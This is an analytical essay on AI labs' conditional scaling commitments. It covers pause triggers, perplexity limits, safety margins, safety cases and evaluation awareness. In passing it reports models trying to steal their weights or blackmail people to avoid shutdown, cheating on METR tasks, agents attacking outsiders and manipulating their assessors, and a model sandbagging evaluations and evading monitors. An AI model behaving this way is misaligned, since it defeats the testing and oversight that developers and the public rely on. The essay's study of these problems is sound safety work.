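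A lab can decide in advance what it will do if tests are inconclusive. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer show that they were unnecessary, without waiting for proof of danger. People who disagreed about the risk could accept this fairly easily because the burden was reasonable. They would probably have found it much harder to agree on a year-long halt based on the same evidence.

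### Outside scrutiny

A written threshold gives outsiders something to check. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) argued that models had come close enough to the labs' own thresholds that people should start refusing some releases. They cited Google's report that Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview had passed the company's early warning threshold for help with cyberattacks. Without a published threshold, they could have said that the model was getting better at hacking, but not that Google itself regarded this as a warning.

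Scrutiny works only if outsiders know both the rule and the result and have some way to respond. In Google's case, the company itself provided the result. A lab that wanted to avoid criticism could test less or publish less, which is partly why Newman and colleagues want governments, academics and civil society to help set and oversee the thresholds.

The labs that promise most also face the most scrutiny. The commenter who doubted the jailbreak protections also recalled more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees had said the policy bound the company as the ropes bound Odysseus to the mast. He regarded the 2026 rewrite as a broken promise. A lab that had never mentioned pausing would not have faced this complaint. In the post, Karnofsky says he would have pushed for a far less ambitious first policy if he had known people would treat it this way.

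But the complaint also shows that the written rule worked as a check, because anyone could compare the old and new texts and see that the pause was gone. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, had earlier suggested how critics could avoid punishing every change. He compared early commitments to a "minimum viable product", which a company releases in a rough state and keeps improving. He thought that instead of complaining about a lack of rigour, critics would do better to ask how often labs revised their frameworks and whether they eventually settled the open questions they had listed. This approach seems fair for changes to a test. When a lab removes the halt itself, critics have good reason to ask what it learned that made the halt a mistake.

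### Example

Rivals can adopt one lab's rule, and governments can make it law. Hubinger thinks governments are good at dealing with an industry when most companies have accepted a standard and a few are ignoring it, because the solution is then obvious. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own. It also believes the principles behind these frameworks helped inform California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's codes of practice for AI. But Anthropic is assessing its own influence, and METR was advising several parties at the time, so some of this might have happened anyway.

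Lawmakers have mostly adopted the duty to publish a framework. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky writes that no law has come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or pauses. Policymakers find it much easier to require what companies already do, so a promise to pause is of little use to them until some company has kept one. Withdrawing the promise also sets an example, though Karnofsky thinks this did limited harm because he believes such a policy would not have slowed any frontier company much.

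AI Lab Watch proposes conditional commitments for measures that would be burdensome and ineffective if one lab took them alone, but good if every frontier lab did. A lab can promise to take such a measure once it has assurance that the others will too, and it should explain what would count as assurance.

OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds comes close to the sort of promise AI Lab Watch describes, but to make that promise, OpenAI would have to name a limit and say what assurance it would accept from its competitors. On 22 November, eight days before Altman and Brockman's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked developers to commit to common limits, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. His proposal that labs agree beforehand on when to stop came nine months after Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause.

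### Conditions written with hindsight

Standards can also slip gradually, without anyone breaking a promise. The short post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* proposes a remedy, which is to imagine what people would have written a few years ago and act as though they had committed to it. In 2020, it suggests, they might have promised to pause if an AI system did any of the following:

- showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour, or pretended to be aligned with its developers' aims
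- broke out of containment in a toy example
- showed some ability to act as an agent, which roughly means carrying out a task over many steps on its own

According to the post, models have now done all these things or come close. It therefore calls for a pause until safety researchers agree on the right protections and labs have put them in place. On this view, a system only has to look potentially dangerous to justify stopping, so it doesn't matter much whether the models strictly met the conditions.

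This list has an obvious weakness as evidence of complacency, because someone who writes a 2020 promise in hindsight can choose things they know have happened. A real, dated list would be a fairer test. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* mentions one from 2024, which called for a ban on autonomous replication, power-seeking, autonomous cyberattacks and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test to hide an ability). It is too recent to show much about slipping standards since 2020, but its signatories did not choose the items in hindsight.

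The condition about agents was a bad choice. Anthropic notes that language models were essentially chat interfaces in September 2023 and that by 2026 they could browse the web, run code and take many steps on their own. A lab bound by that condition might have had to stop work because it had built an ordinary product, such as a useful coding assistant.

Deception is harder to dismiss, because a model that misleads its testers makes tests for every other danger less reliable. Newman and colleagues quote Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4 sometimes took "extremely harmful actions" in testing, such as trying to steal its own weights or blackmail people it thought were about to shut it down. Anthropic decided this was not a major new risk and released the model with its ASL-3 protections against theft and misuse. A careful person in 2020 might well have expected such a result to halt work,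 at least for a while.

A lab that drops a condition should be able to explain why meeting it no longer indicates danger. A lack of terrible outcomes after models met the condition is not enough. If Northfield took a 2 percent risk of harm five times, it would escape harm about 90 percent of the time (0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90), so five safe launches would barely distinguish it from a lab taking no risk. In the Carnegie Endowment primer, Karnofsky warned that many early tests could look ill-conceived within a year or two. That is a good reason to replace a bad condition with a better one, but not to remove it without a replacement.

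### Conditional halts or an immediate pause

The retroactive argument is a case for pausing now, but Hubinger thinks people who want a pause should support conditional halts instead. Anyone who wants a pause rather than a permanent stop must have some idea of what would end it, and he suggests writing that into the labs' policies.

His plan depends on the difference between two kinds of evaluation. A capability evaluation tests whether a model could do something dangerous if it tried, and he thought careful work could make such evaluations reliable. A safety evaluation tests whether the model would try, and nobody knew how to do that reliably. Labs could therefore start with rules based on capability. For models that might be able to take over, their policies would include an explicit blank that they would fill in once researchers could test how well developers understood a model's inner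 workings. If nobody solved that problem in time, the labs would have to stop scaling and put their resources into solving it.

Critics in the comments thought the blank was the most important part. One said the labs were asking to be trusted to work it out later and allowed to keep scaling in the meantime, and feared that policymakers would get too rosy a picture. Joe Collman objected to the name "responsible scaling policy", since a "responsible fishing policy" implies that the fishing will continue. He wanted policies to say openly that a halt might last for years, and warned that labs might reinterpret their promises when it mattered most and keep scaling. *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* argued that the framework would do harm by default and that labs should build on standard risk management.

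The two proposals are more similar logically than politically. A condition that today's models already meet would produce a pause today, and Hubinger accepts that a full stop could be written as thresholds that are essentially impossible to meet. He and his critics disagree mostly about what labs should do before anyone can specify the threshold. He would let labs scale until they reach it, while his critics would rather they stop first.

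Collman's warning has held up well in Anthropic's case. The company left its higher safety levels largely undefined, then dropped the commitment to pause before reaching them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity, said in a post quoted by thezvi that he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever had "the faintest, tiniest credence" in the policy. But the 2023 campaign for an immediate pause did not stop the labs either, and the conditional policies at least produced some working safeguards. That may be a reasonable start for someone who thinks the next training run is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but anyone who thinks it could well cause one would need a rule that covers that run, not only later models.

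## Choosing the trigger

The trigger determines whether a rule covers the next training run or only later ones. Labs and their critics have discussed at least six kinds: training compute (the amount of calculation a training run takes), dangerous capabilities in tests, the estimated probability of harm, incidents, the pace of AI-driven research, and perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text). A good trigger goes off before the danger arrives, works the same way at every lab, and is hard to game. None of the six does all three. Tested capabilities are probably still the best basis for a halt, provided the lab sets its threshold well below the level it considers dangerous. Perplexity would be more useful for deciding when to run the tests than for triggering a halt.

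| Trigger | Can a lab measure it before the danger arrives? | Can outsiders compare labs? | How a lab could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, before training starts | Fairly well | Use better methods, or move compute to later stages |
| Dangerous capabilities | Yes, if the threshold has a margin | Only with shared tests and scoring | Put little effort into the tests |
| Estimated probability of harm | In principle | Poorly | Shade several assumptions slightly |
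| Incidents | Only if a near miss comes first | Only if labs look equally hard | Monitor less, or report less |
| Pace of AI-driven research | Late, because a rate takes time to measure | Poorly | Credit staff with work that AI did |
| Perplexity | Yes, during pretraining | After adjustment, on shared text | Make the model worse at predicting the test text |

### Training compute

A lab can calculate training compute before training starts. Pretraining takes roughly six operations per weight for each token of text, a token being a word or part of one. A model with 1 trillion weights trained on 20 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. Outsiders can roughly check the total without seeing the model, using the number of chips and the electricity they draw.

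A fixed limit on training compute allows better models every year, because the same compute produces a better model as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency tripled every year, as in Anthropic's example, then after two years a lab could stay within the limit and train a model that would originally have taken nine times as much compute. If the limit covered only pretraining, the lab could also move compute to later stages of training.

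Zach Stein-Perlman still prefers caps on compute to any limit on what models can do. In a comment on *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), he argues that a lab barred from training a stronger model will keep discovering better methods, and that this stored progress could arrive all at once, for example if China stole it. A cap on all of a lab's compute, including experiments, would slow the discoveries too. This is a good argument for using compute caps to slow the whole field, but a weaker one for using compute as a trigger, because nobody can work out from the size of a training run which safeguards the model will need.

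### Tested capabilities

Most frameworks use dangerous capabilities as the trigger because these are closest to what people fear, although testing for them is difficult. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, Amodei proposes a law that would let regulators block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

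A test saturates when models do so well on it that it no longer separates strong models from very strong ones. The usual remedy is to write harder tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, and increased the number that would take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. A saturated test can still trigger a halt if passing it is what the lab fears. It is much less useful if only a failure is informative, as with Anthropic's quick biology tests.

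METR ran into another problem in June 2026, when it tried to estimate the 50 percent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks the model completes half the time. The model often tried to cheat, and the estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts. METR (2026) got about 11.3 hours when it counted them as failures, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. When it excluded them, the estimate rose to 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400. When it counted them as successes, the estimate passed 270 hours, far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the lowest estimate puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February, while the highest is nearly seven working weeks.

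If a lab had promised to halt at 40 hours, it could have continued under METR's standard scoring but would have had to stop under either of the others. METR did not consider any of the numbers robust. A lab using such a test as a trigger therefore needs to specify in advance how it will be scored and what happens if the testers cannot give a reliable answer. It would be safer to treat an unreliable result as crossing the threshold, since cheating on a task does not show that a model is unable to do it.

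Tests can also understate a model's ability because of poor elicitation. Elicitation means getting the best performance out of a model through better prompts, tools or extra training. A low score may mean that the model is weak or that the testers did not try hard enough, and a lab facing a costly halt has little reason to try harder. Even honest testers can use only the methods available at the time. According to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, GPT-4 could already make productive use of step-by-step reasoning, and this prompted the later work that produced reasoning models. Testers could not have applied the methods from that later work to GPT-4 when it came out in 2023.

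### How large a margin

These problems are why a threshold has to sit below the dangerous level. The lab needs room for three things: growth in ability before the next test result arrives, improvements in elicitation after the test, and error in the test itself. If each multiplies the model's apparent ability, then

threshold = dangerous level ÷ (growth × elicitation × error).

Suppose Northfield decides that a model able to work alone on month-long (160-hour) tasks would be too dangerous for its present safeguards. Time horizons are doubling every four months. Northfield tests every three months and needs another month to analyse the results, so ability can double between one result and the next. It guesses that better tools could double the horizon again. It also allows a factor of 3.5 for error, because the top of METR's interval under standard scoring, 40 hours, was about 3.5 times the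 estimate of 11.3 hours. The threshold is then 160 ÷ (2 × 2 × 3.5), or about 11.4 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would have fallen just short on METR's lowest estimate and far exceeded the threshold on the other two.

The threshold depends heavily on the testing interval. If Northfield tested every seven months instead of every three, ability could double twice before the next result, and the threshold would fall to about 5.7 hours. Monthly testing would raise it to about 16 hours. Northfield would have a commercial reason to test often, since it could train stronger models under the same rule. But even continuous testing with instant results would only raise the threshold to about 23 hours, because the allowances for elicitation and error would remain.

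Setting a threshold this way is pointless if the test is very uncertain. With the cheating attempts excluded, the top of METR's interval was about 160 times its estimate. Using that ratio as the error factor would put the threshold at 15 minutes. Labs would need to improve the test rather than tighten the threshold.

Anthropic was right that the science could not support a figure as precise as its old sixfold buffer, but a lab that is unsure how large its margin should be normally has reason to make it larger, even though a larger margin will sometimes halt a harmless model. The interval should depend on progress as well as the calendar. If AI tools sped up research so that ability doubled every two months, ability would double twice in Northfield's four-month interval, and Northfield's margin would be half what it needed.

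### Probabilities, incidents and research speed

An estimate of the probability of harm is attractive because it combines everything the lab knows, including what it knows about its safeguards, but it depends on many judgements. Suppose Northfield puts the chance that a capable group tries to misuse its model at 50 percent, the chance that the model would make the difference at 20 percent, and the chance that safeguards fail at 10 percent. The product is 1 percent. If Northfield revises these estimates to 40, 15 and 8 percent, the product falls to 0.48 percent. None of these changes looks unreasonable, but together they would take Northfield from the edge of a 1 percent trigger to well below it.

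An estimated probability is worth publishing with a decision but makes a poor trigger, partly because an auditor could ask for the reasons behind it but would often have no better numbers. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports independent audits of the labs' risk reports and has found the reports revealing, but he doubts that anyone could specify a report that a lab couldn't easily game if it wanted to. He notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's SB 53 while keeping its RSP alongside it.

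A trigger based on incidents requires no forecast. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes an incident cited by Amodei that involved OpenAI and Hugging Face. AI agents allegedly went beyond their tasks, attacked unrelated targets and tried to manipulate the system assessing them. The incident caused little damage, but Amodei argued that more capable agents behaving the same way could cause far more. A lab could promise to halt whenever one of its agents attacks an outsider, and almost anyone could tell whether that had happened.

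An incident trigger works only if the first serious failure is a small one. It also penalises labs that look for problems, because a lab that reads its agents' logs will find more incidents than one that doesn't. The commitment should therefore include a minimum standard of monitoring and cover incidents that outsiders discover. With those additions, it is a sensible backstop for dangers that nobody thought to test for.

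AI-driven research can move fast enough to overtake every other safeguard. Anthropic's policy uses a doubling in the pace of progress as one sign of a highly capable model, and Amodei wants legal limits on the speed of self-improvement. But a rate takes time to measure. If a lab compares two consecutive six-month periods and finds that research has doubled in speed, it will already have made a year's ordinary progress in the second. The lab must also decide how much of the speed to attribute to AI. Pachocki attributes OpenAI's steep pretraining gains in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to automation, though he says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. He may well be right, but outsiders cannot check. A trigger based on the speed of progress, whatever its cause, would at least avoid the need to settle how much AI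 contributed.

### Pachocki's proposal

Pachocki suggested such a measure in a post that OpenAI published on 22 November 2026. He proposed common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", that developers would commit not to cross until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone. His example was a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The industry would start with one limit and set others later.

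A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Log-perplexity is the average of −log *p* over a piece of text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 37 percent, since *e*⁻⁰·⁹⁹ ≈ 0.37. ("Typically" here means the geometric average.) OpenAI published these scores:

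| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4: productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | "Transformative" abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | The model that began solving open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Further transformative abilities, which he expects but cannot name |

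The mathematics model is 0.06 from the near edge of that last window, a smaller gap than the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If Pachocki is right about the window, a limit with any margin should be set below 0.70.

The main attraction of perplexity is that a lab can track it throughout pretraining, before it has taught the model to follow instructions and before anyone knows what the model can do. Perplexity also reflects better methods as well as more compute. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Tenobrus, a pseudonymous METR employee speaking personally, who was unsure that perplexity was exactly the right metric for pacing but thought it much better than compute, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency. Perplexity reflects better methods whether people or AI systems invented them. Pachocki thinks AI could produce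 an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and he doubts that work on alignment and monitoring would keep up.

Pachocki lists four weaknesses himself. The first is that labs' scores are hard to compare. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 130. One splits the passage into 130 tokens and scores 130 ÷ 130 = 1.00, while the other splits it into 160 and scores 130 ÷ 160 ≈ 0.81. The gap is more than twice that between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, though neither model is better. Davidmanheim complained that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so Anthropic would reach a naive limit sooner, and that a good-faith offer would not leave rivals to point this out. OpenAI employees replied that nobody had made a specific proposal yet and that the adjustment was not hard. They are right that the adjustment is not hard, since dividing the total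 loss by the number of characters would remove the difference in this example.

The choice of text is harder to fix. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, OpenAI measured its models on a fixed snapshot of its own code, which rivals presumably do not have. Toby Ord, who has written about AI and compute, objected that recent models train more heavily on code, so the chart may exaggerate their general progress. The labs would need to agree on common texts, and each would have reason to prefer texts on which its own models did badly.

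The second weakness is that perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about. O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, argues that perplexity cannot show what an agent will do with an API key (a password that lets software use an online service). He would rather test how models complete tasks and whether they respect the limits of their access. Pachocki answers that lower perplexity leads to abilities nobody has thought of testing. But he concedes that it was not clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which score, and Yudkowsky said that nobody on Earth had predicted it. A lab can therefore use perplexity as a sign that new abilities may be coming, but not to decide which safeguards to build.

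Pachocki's third weakness is that perplexity misses advances outside pretraining. The fourth is that nobody knows the lowest possible loss, which must be above zero because some text is inherently unpredictable. If this floor is 0.60, a fall from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the avoidable error (from 0.16 to 0.08). If the floor is 0.30, the same fall removes about 17 percent of it (from 0.46 to 0.38). As models approach the floor, smaller improvements in perplexity will correspond to larger gains in ability, so a limit that looks cautious could trigger a halt too late.

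Critics added a fifth weakness, that a lab could make its score worse on purpose. If a token made up 1 percent of the test text and a lab made its model 400 times less confident about that token, log-perplexity would rise by about ln 400 ÷ 100 ≈ 0.06. That would turn a 0.70 into a 0.76 while leaving the model almost as useful as before. Stein-Perlman thinks such tricks would surely be easy. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage would be easy on a known dataset, but thinks perplexity is still harder to game than most alternatives. Pachocki points out that research teams have worked for years to improve perplexity and that it has remained a useful measure. That record is less reassuring because those teams were all trying to lower perplexity, and a limit would give them a reason to raise it for the first time.

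Pachocki's proposal, like OpenAI's post of 30 November, leaves the details open. PYMNTS noted that he set no first limit or date. He also did not say what the milestone was, how anyone would measure it, or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). He had offered a starting point for negotiation, and OpenAI gave up some commercial secrecy to do so. Mowshowitz called on Anthropic and Google to publish their own scores, and observed that Anthropic says it prefers capability tests but has not named a concrete alternative.

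### What a perplexity limit would have missed

The third weakness is the most serious, and past models show how much it matters. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's chart as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in that time came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a single capability score. In its 2026 table, the score rises from 125.8 for GPT-4 to 153.8 for GPT-5.2, or roughly ten points a year.

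If the labs had agreed in 2023 to stop slightly beyond GPT-4's perplexity, the limit would probably have ruled out GPT-4.5, a larger model, but allowed GPT-5.2. They would have believed they had stopped at about GPT-4's level while building much more capable systems. Part of the gap may be an error in the chart, since OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens with GPT-4o and may not have corrected for it. Mowshowitz doubts Ord's suggestion that the curve's shape is an artefact but accepts that it is possible.

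A test on other companies' models points the same way. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He measured each base model's perplexity on code, corrected for differences in tokens, and fitted a linear formula to predict Epoch's score from perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so progress at fixed perplexity was 52 percent as fast (95 percent confidence interval, 35 to 75 percent). The result hardly changed when he used web text or other material instead, which partly answers Ord's objection about code.

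If Ivanov's result applies to the frontier labs, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress, so a gain of 28 points would take about four years instead of two. Ivanov says the result may not apply to them, and he thinks halving the rate might still be worthwhile. The slowdown could easily be smaller, because his models come from a period when labs could also improve pretraining. Under a limit, they would put more of their money and staff into other kinds of improvement.

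Events in 2026 make a stronger case for using perplexity as the trigger. OpenAI's pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and a limit of 0.80 would have stopped the company before it reached the model that started solving open mathematics problems. A lab that waited for capability tests might have had little warning, because Pachocki says the results started once OpenAI upgraded to that model. But nobody in 2023 had a good reason to choose 0.80 over 0.85 or 0.75.

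OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, is a harder case. Mowshowitz sees a huge leap in pretraining between GPT-5.2 and this model, but in *AI #197* also found it more intelligent yet worse in many practical ways. Willison (2026) noted that it scored slightly lower than the rival model Fable 5.2 on various benchmarks. Perhaps perplexity exaggerates what the model can do. Or perhaps OpenAI has not yet learned to draw out abilities the model already has, in which case today's test scores are too low and perplexity is the better warning. The scores alone cannot settle this, so a large fall in perplexity without a matching rise in test results is a reason to test much more thoroughly.

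That suggests a more modest use for perplexity than the one Pachocki proposes. A lab could promise to run its full set of dangerous-capability tests whenever log-perplexity had fallen by, say, 0.02 since the last set, and to halt if the results reached a threshold set with a proper safety margin. Differences between labs would matter less because the lab would compare its models only with its own earlier ones, the comparison Mowshowitz thinks matters most at first. A false score could delay a test but would not give the lab permission to keep scaling. Because perplexity doesn't reflect the effects of post-training, the lab would also need to test after every major change to its post-training, and every few months regardless.

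## What would show that scaling can safely continue

Once a trigger has halted a training run, the lab needs to know what would justify resuming it. Under a weak standard, the lab may resume if it looked for the danger and found no evidence of it. Under a strict standard, it may resume only with positive evidence that the danger is absent or under control. A lab with excellent tests would usually make the same decision under both. The choice matters for a lab with poor tests, which seldom find anything and so would usually allow it to resume under the weak standard but not the strict one.

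Suppose Northfield has halted because it sees a 20 percent chance that its model deceives testers. The model then passes a new set of tests that an honest model would always pass. If the tests catch half of deceptive models, the chance of deception falls only to 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.80), or about 11 percent. If they catch 95 percent, it falls to 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.80), or about 1 percent. Because the model's score is the same in both cases, Northfield would also have to measure how often the tests catch deception to meet the strict standard, for instance by training some small models to deceive and counting how many the tests catch.

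Under the strict standard, the halt also continues when the evidence is unclear. OpenAI used roughly this standard in August 2026, when it kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it would use smaller training runs and evaluations to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". Alignment here means that a model reliably acts as its developers intend. The wording put the burden of proof on those who wanted to resume, but it didn't specify how much evidence they needed, so OpenAI could decide that later.

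### The parts of a safety case

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases for this purpose. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a report that argues step by step, from evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) gives a similar definition but refers to a system that is acceptably safe *to deploy*. A release condition for scaling has to extend the method to training.

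Suppose Northfield wants to resume training with agents that write and run code. Its case might have these parts:

| Part | Northfield's version |
|---|---|
| Claim | No agent will reach the open internet during the next three weeks of training. |
| Argument | An agent would have to get through a sandbox (a closed environment that limits what a program can touch), a virtual machine and a network barrier. |
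| Evidence | Over two months, attackers using Northfield's best finished model got out of the sandbox twice but never got through the virtual machine. |
| Assumptions | The new model will not be much better at hacking than the one the attackers used. |
| Rebuttals | All three barriers use software from one supplier, so a single flaw might open them all. Northfield has replaced the software in one barrier. |

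The rebuttal matters most here because the barriers might not fail independently. If each barrier fails in one run out of 100, and the failures are independent, all three fail together in one run out of a million (0.01³). If a single flaw in the shared software opens all of them, they could fail together in as many as one run out of 100. Northfield could present the same test results in either case, so someone would notice the difference only by asking how the barriers might fail together.

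The case that an AI system is safe usually rests on one or more of three arguments: the model lacks the ability to do the harm, safeguards would stop it, or people can trust the model not to try. Britain's AI Security Institute wrote in 2024 that existing models lacked the abilities needed for some severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control, so capability tests were enough to argue that they were safe in those respects. Researchers have since written a template for arguing that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks. They work out how an attack would unfold, choose tasks that represent its steps, and test the model on them.

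The argument that a model is unable to cause serious harm is the easiest to check, but it eventually becomes false as models improve. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore can't argue that Astra is unable to hack, so it has to show that safeguards or the model's own behaviour will prevent the harm.

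AISI and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy models, have sketched how a lab could argue that its safeguards would stop a model it uses internally from stealing sensitive data. To test the safeguards, one team tries to make the theft succeed while another runs the protections. An advantage of this method is that the lab can assume the worst about the model's intentions. But it works only if the attacking team is at least as resourceful as the model would be, which is plausible now but will become less so.

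An argument from trust has to rule out scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers don't share. In 2024 Anthropic described a hypothetical model whose developers couldn't rule out that it could cause a catastrophe, and could also fail capability tests on purpose or undermine monitoring. A low score on a dangerous-capability test would be weak evidence that such a model lacked the capability, because it might have failed deliberately. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, worked with AISI, METR and others on a possible safety case against scheming. *Toward safety cases for AI scheming* introduces their work and states that it lacks details a strong case would need.

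These arguments can support one another at different times. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says the company relies more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment, and more on alignment as the model gains wider access. That order is sensible, but it means the company relies most on the argument from trust when a failure would do the most damage.

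### What 3,000 clean tests can show

Much of the evidence in any of these cases will be tests that the model passed. Joshua Clymer, quoted in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases?*, points out that a model may have problems too rare to show up in testing but common enough to occur in use.

Suppose Northfield runs 3,000 independent tests and the model fails none of them. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of passing every test is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5 percent. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is roughly 3 ÷ 3,000, or 0.1 percent. The true rate may be much lower, even zero. But Northfield can't exclude a rate of 0.1 percent on this evidence, and that rate would mean about 10,000 failures over 10 million uses.

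Whether 10,000 failures would be tolerable depends on how serious each one is. Northfield might accept 10,000 rude answers, but not 10,000 attempts to switch off a monitoring system. To lower the bound to one failure in 10 million uses, it would need about 30 million tests without a failure. If a single failure could cause a catastrophe, it would need some other kind of evidence, such as evidence that a barrier would stop the harm even when the model fails.

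The tests also have to be independent. If Northfield wrote 30 scenarios and reworded each of them 100 times, and the model treats all versions of a scenario alike, Northfield has in effect run only 30 tests, and the bound is about 10 percent. Labs can use another model to generate thousands of test questions, so a large number of tests in a report may be much weaker evidence than it appears.

### Tests that the model recognises

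The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. A model that recognises it is being tested (evaluation awareness) may behave better than usual. Suppose Northfield's model recognises 90 percent of the tests and never fails those. Then only 300 of the 3,000 results show how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real. The bound rises to 3 ÷ 300, or 1 percent, which allows 100,000 failures in 10 million uses. If the model recognises every test, the clean results place no limit on its failure rate in use, and more tests of the same kind won't help.

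Researchers can measure how well a model recognises tests by asking it to sort a mix of records from tests and real use. They can also search its written reasoning for remarks about being tested. Neither method shows whether recognising a test changes the model's behaviour. To find that out, researchers have to give the model the same task with and without the clues that reveal a test, and compare how it behaves. A safety case should report the difference, because a model that often recognises tests but behaves the same either way is less worrying than one that seldom recognises them but cheats whenever it fails to.

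OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) discusses evaluation awareness as part of the question of whether results from a fixed set of tests carry over to real use. OpenAI also monitors models during training and internal use, simulates deployment, and has auditors try to provoke bad behaviour. In his November post for OpenAI, Pachocki predicted that models would become more aware of when they are being evaluated or trained, and that today's main methods of auditing alignment would work less well.

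Simulated deployment is probably the most useful of these methods for catching a model that behaves well only in obvious tests, because tasks drawn from real work should give the model fewer clues that it is being tested than invented ones. OpenAI ran Astra on more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, the company's coding agent, and says that Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That shows only that Astra did better than Sol on this measure. A release condition also needs to specify how many flags would be acceptable.

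Tests can miss failures even when no model is behaving strategically. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work on long tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and began monitoring the model's whole course of action before restoring limited access. A bound calculated from the original tests would have been wrong, whether the model behaved differently because it knew the work was real or the tests were just too short.

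### Monitorability as a release condition

If tests become unreliable, a lab can watch what its models do in ordinary work, provided the models remain monitorable. OpenAI gives the example of a monitorable model that writes in its reasoning that it intends to cheat. A model that cheats without writing this down is harder to catch.

Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models in OpenAI's tests, according to the report on the model quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. In tests without interference, Astra's written reasoning revealed less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. When OpenAI tried to make it evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. Forkast, a trade publication, puts Astra's score for controlling its own written reasoning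 at 60.9 percent, against 16.1 percent for Sol.

OpenAI found that Astra evaded the monitors mainly when testers told it to, and saw no sign that the model was hiding messages in innocent-looking text. OpenAI therefore thinks the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also found Astra less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions.

However, worse monitoring can make a model look better aligned than it is. Suppose Sol misbehaves 100 times and monitors catch 90 percent of incidents, producing 90 flags. If Astra produces 45 flags but monitors catch only 60 percent of its incidents, it has misbehaved 75 times. Flags have halved, but misbehaviour has fallen by only a quarter. These catch rates are invented, and OpenAI's monitors also examine a model's actions, which may be harder to disguise than its reasoning. Still, a lab that reports fewer flags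 should also report the catch rate.

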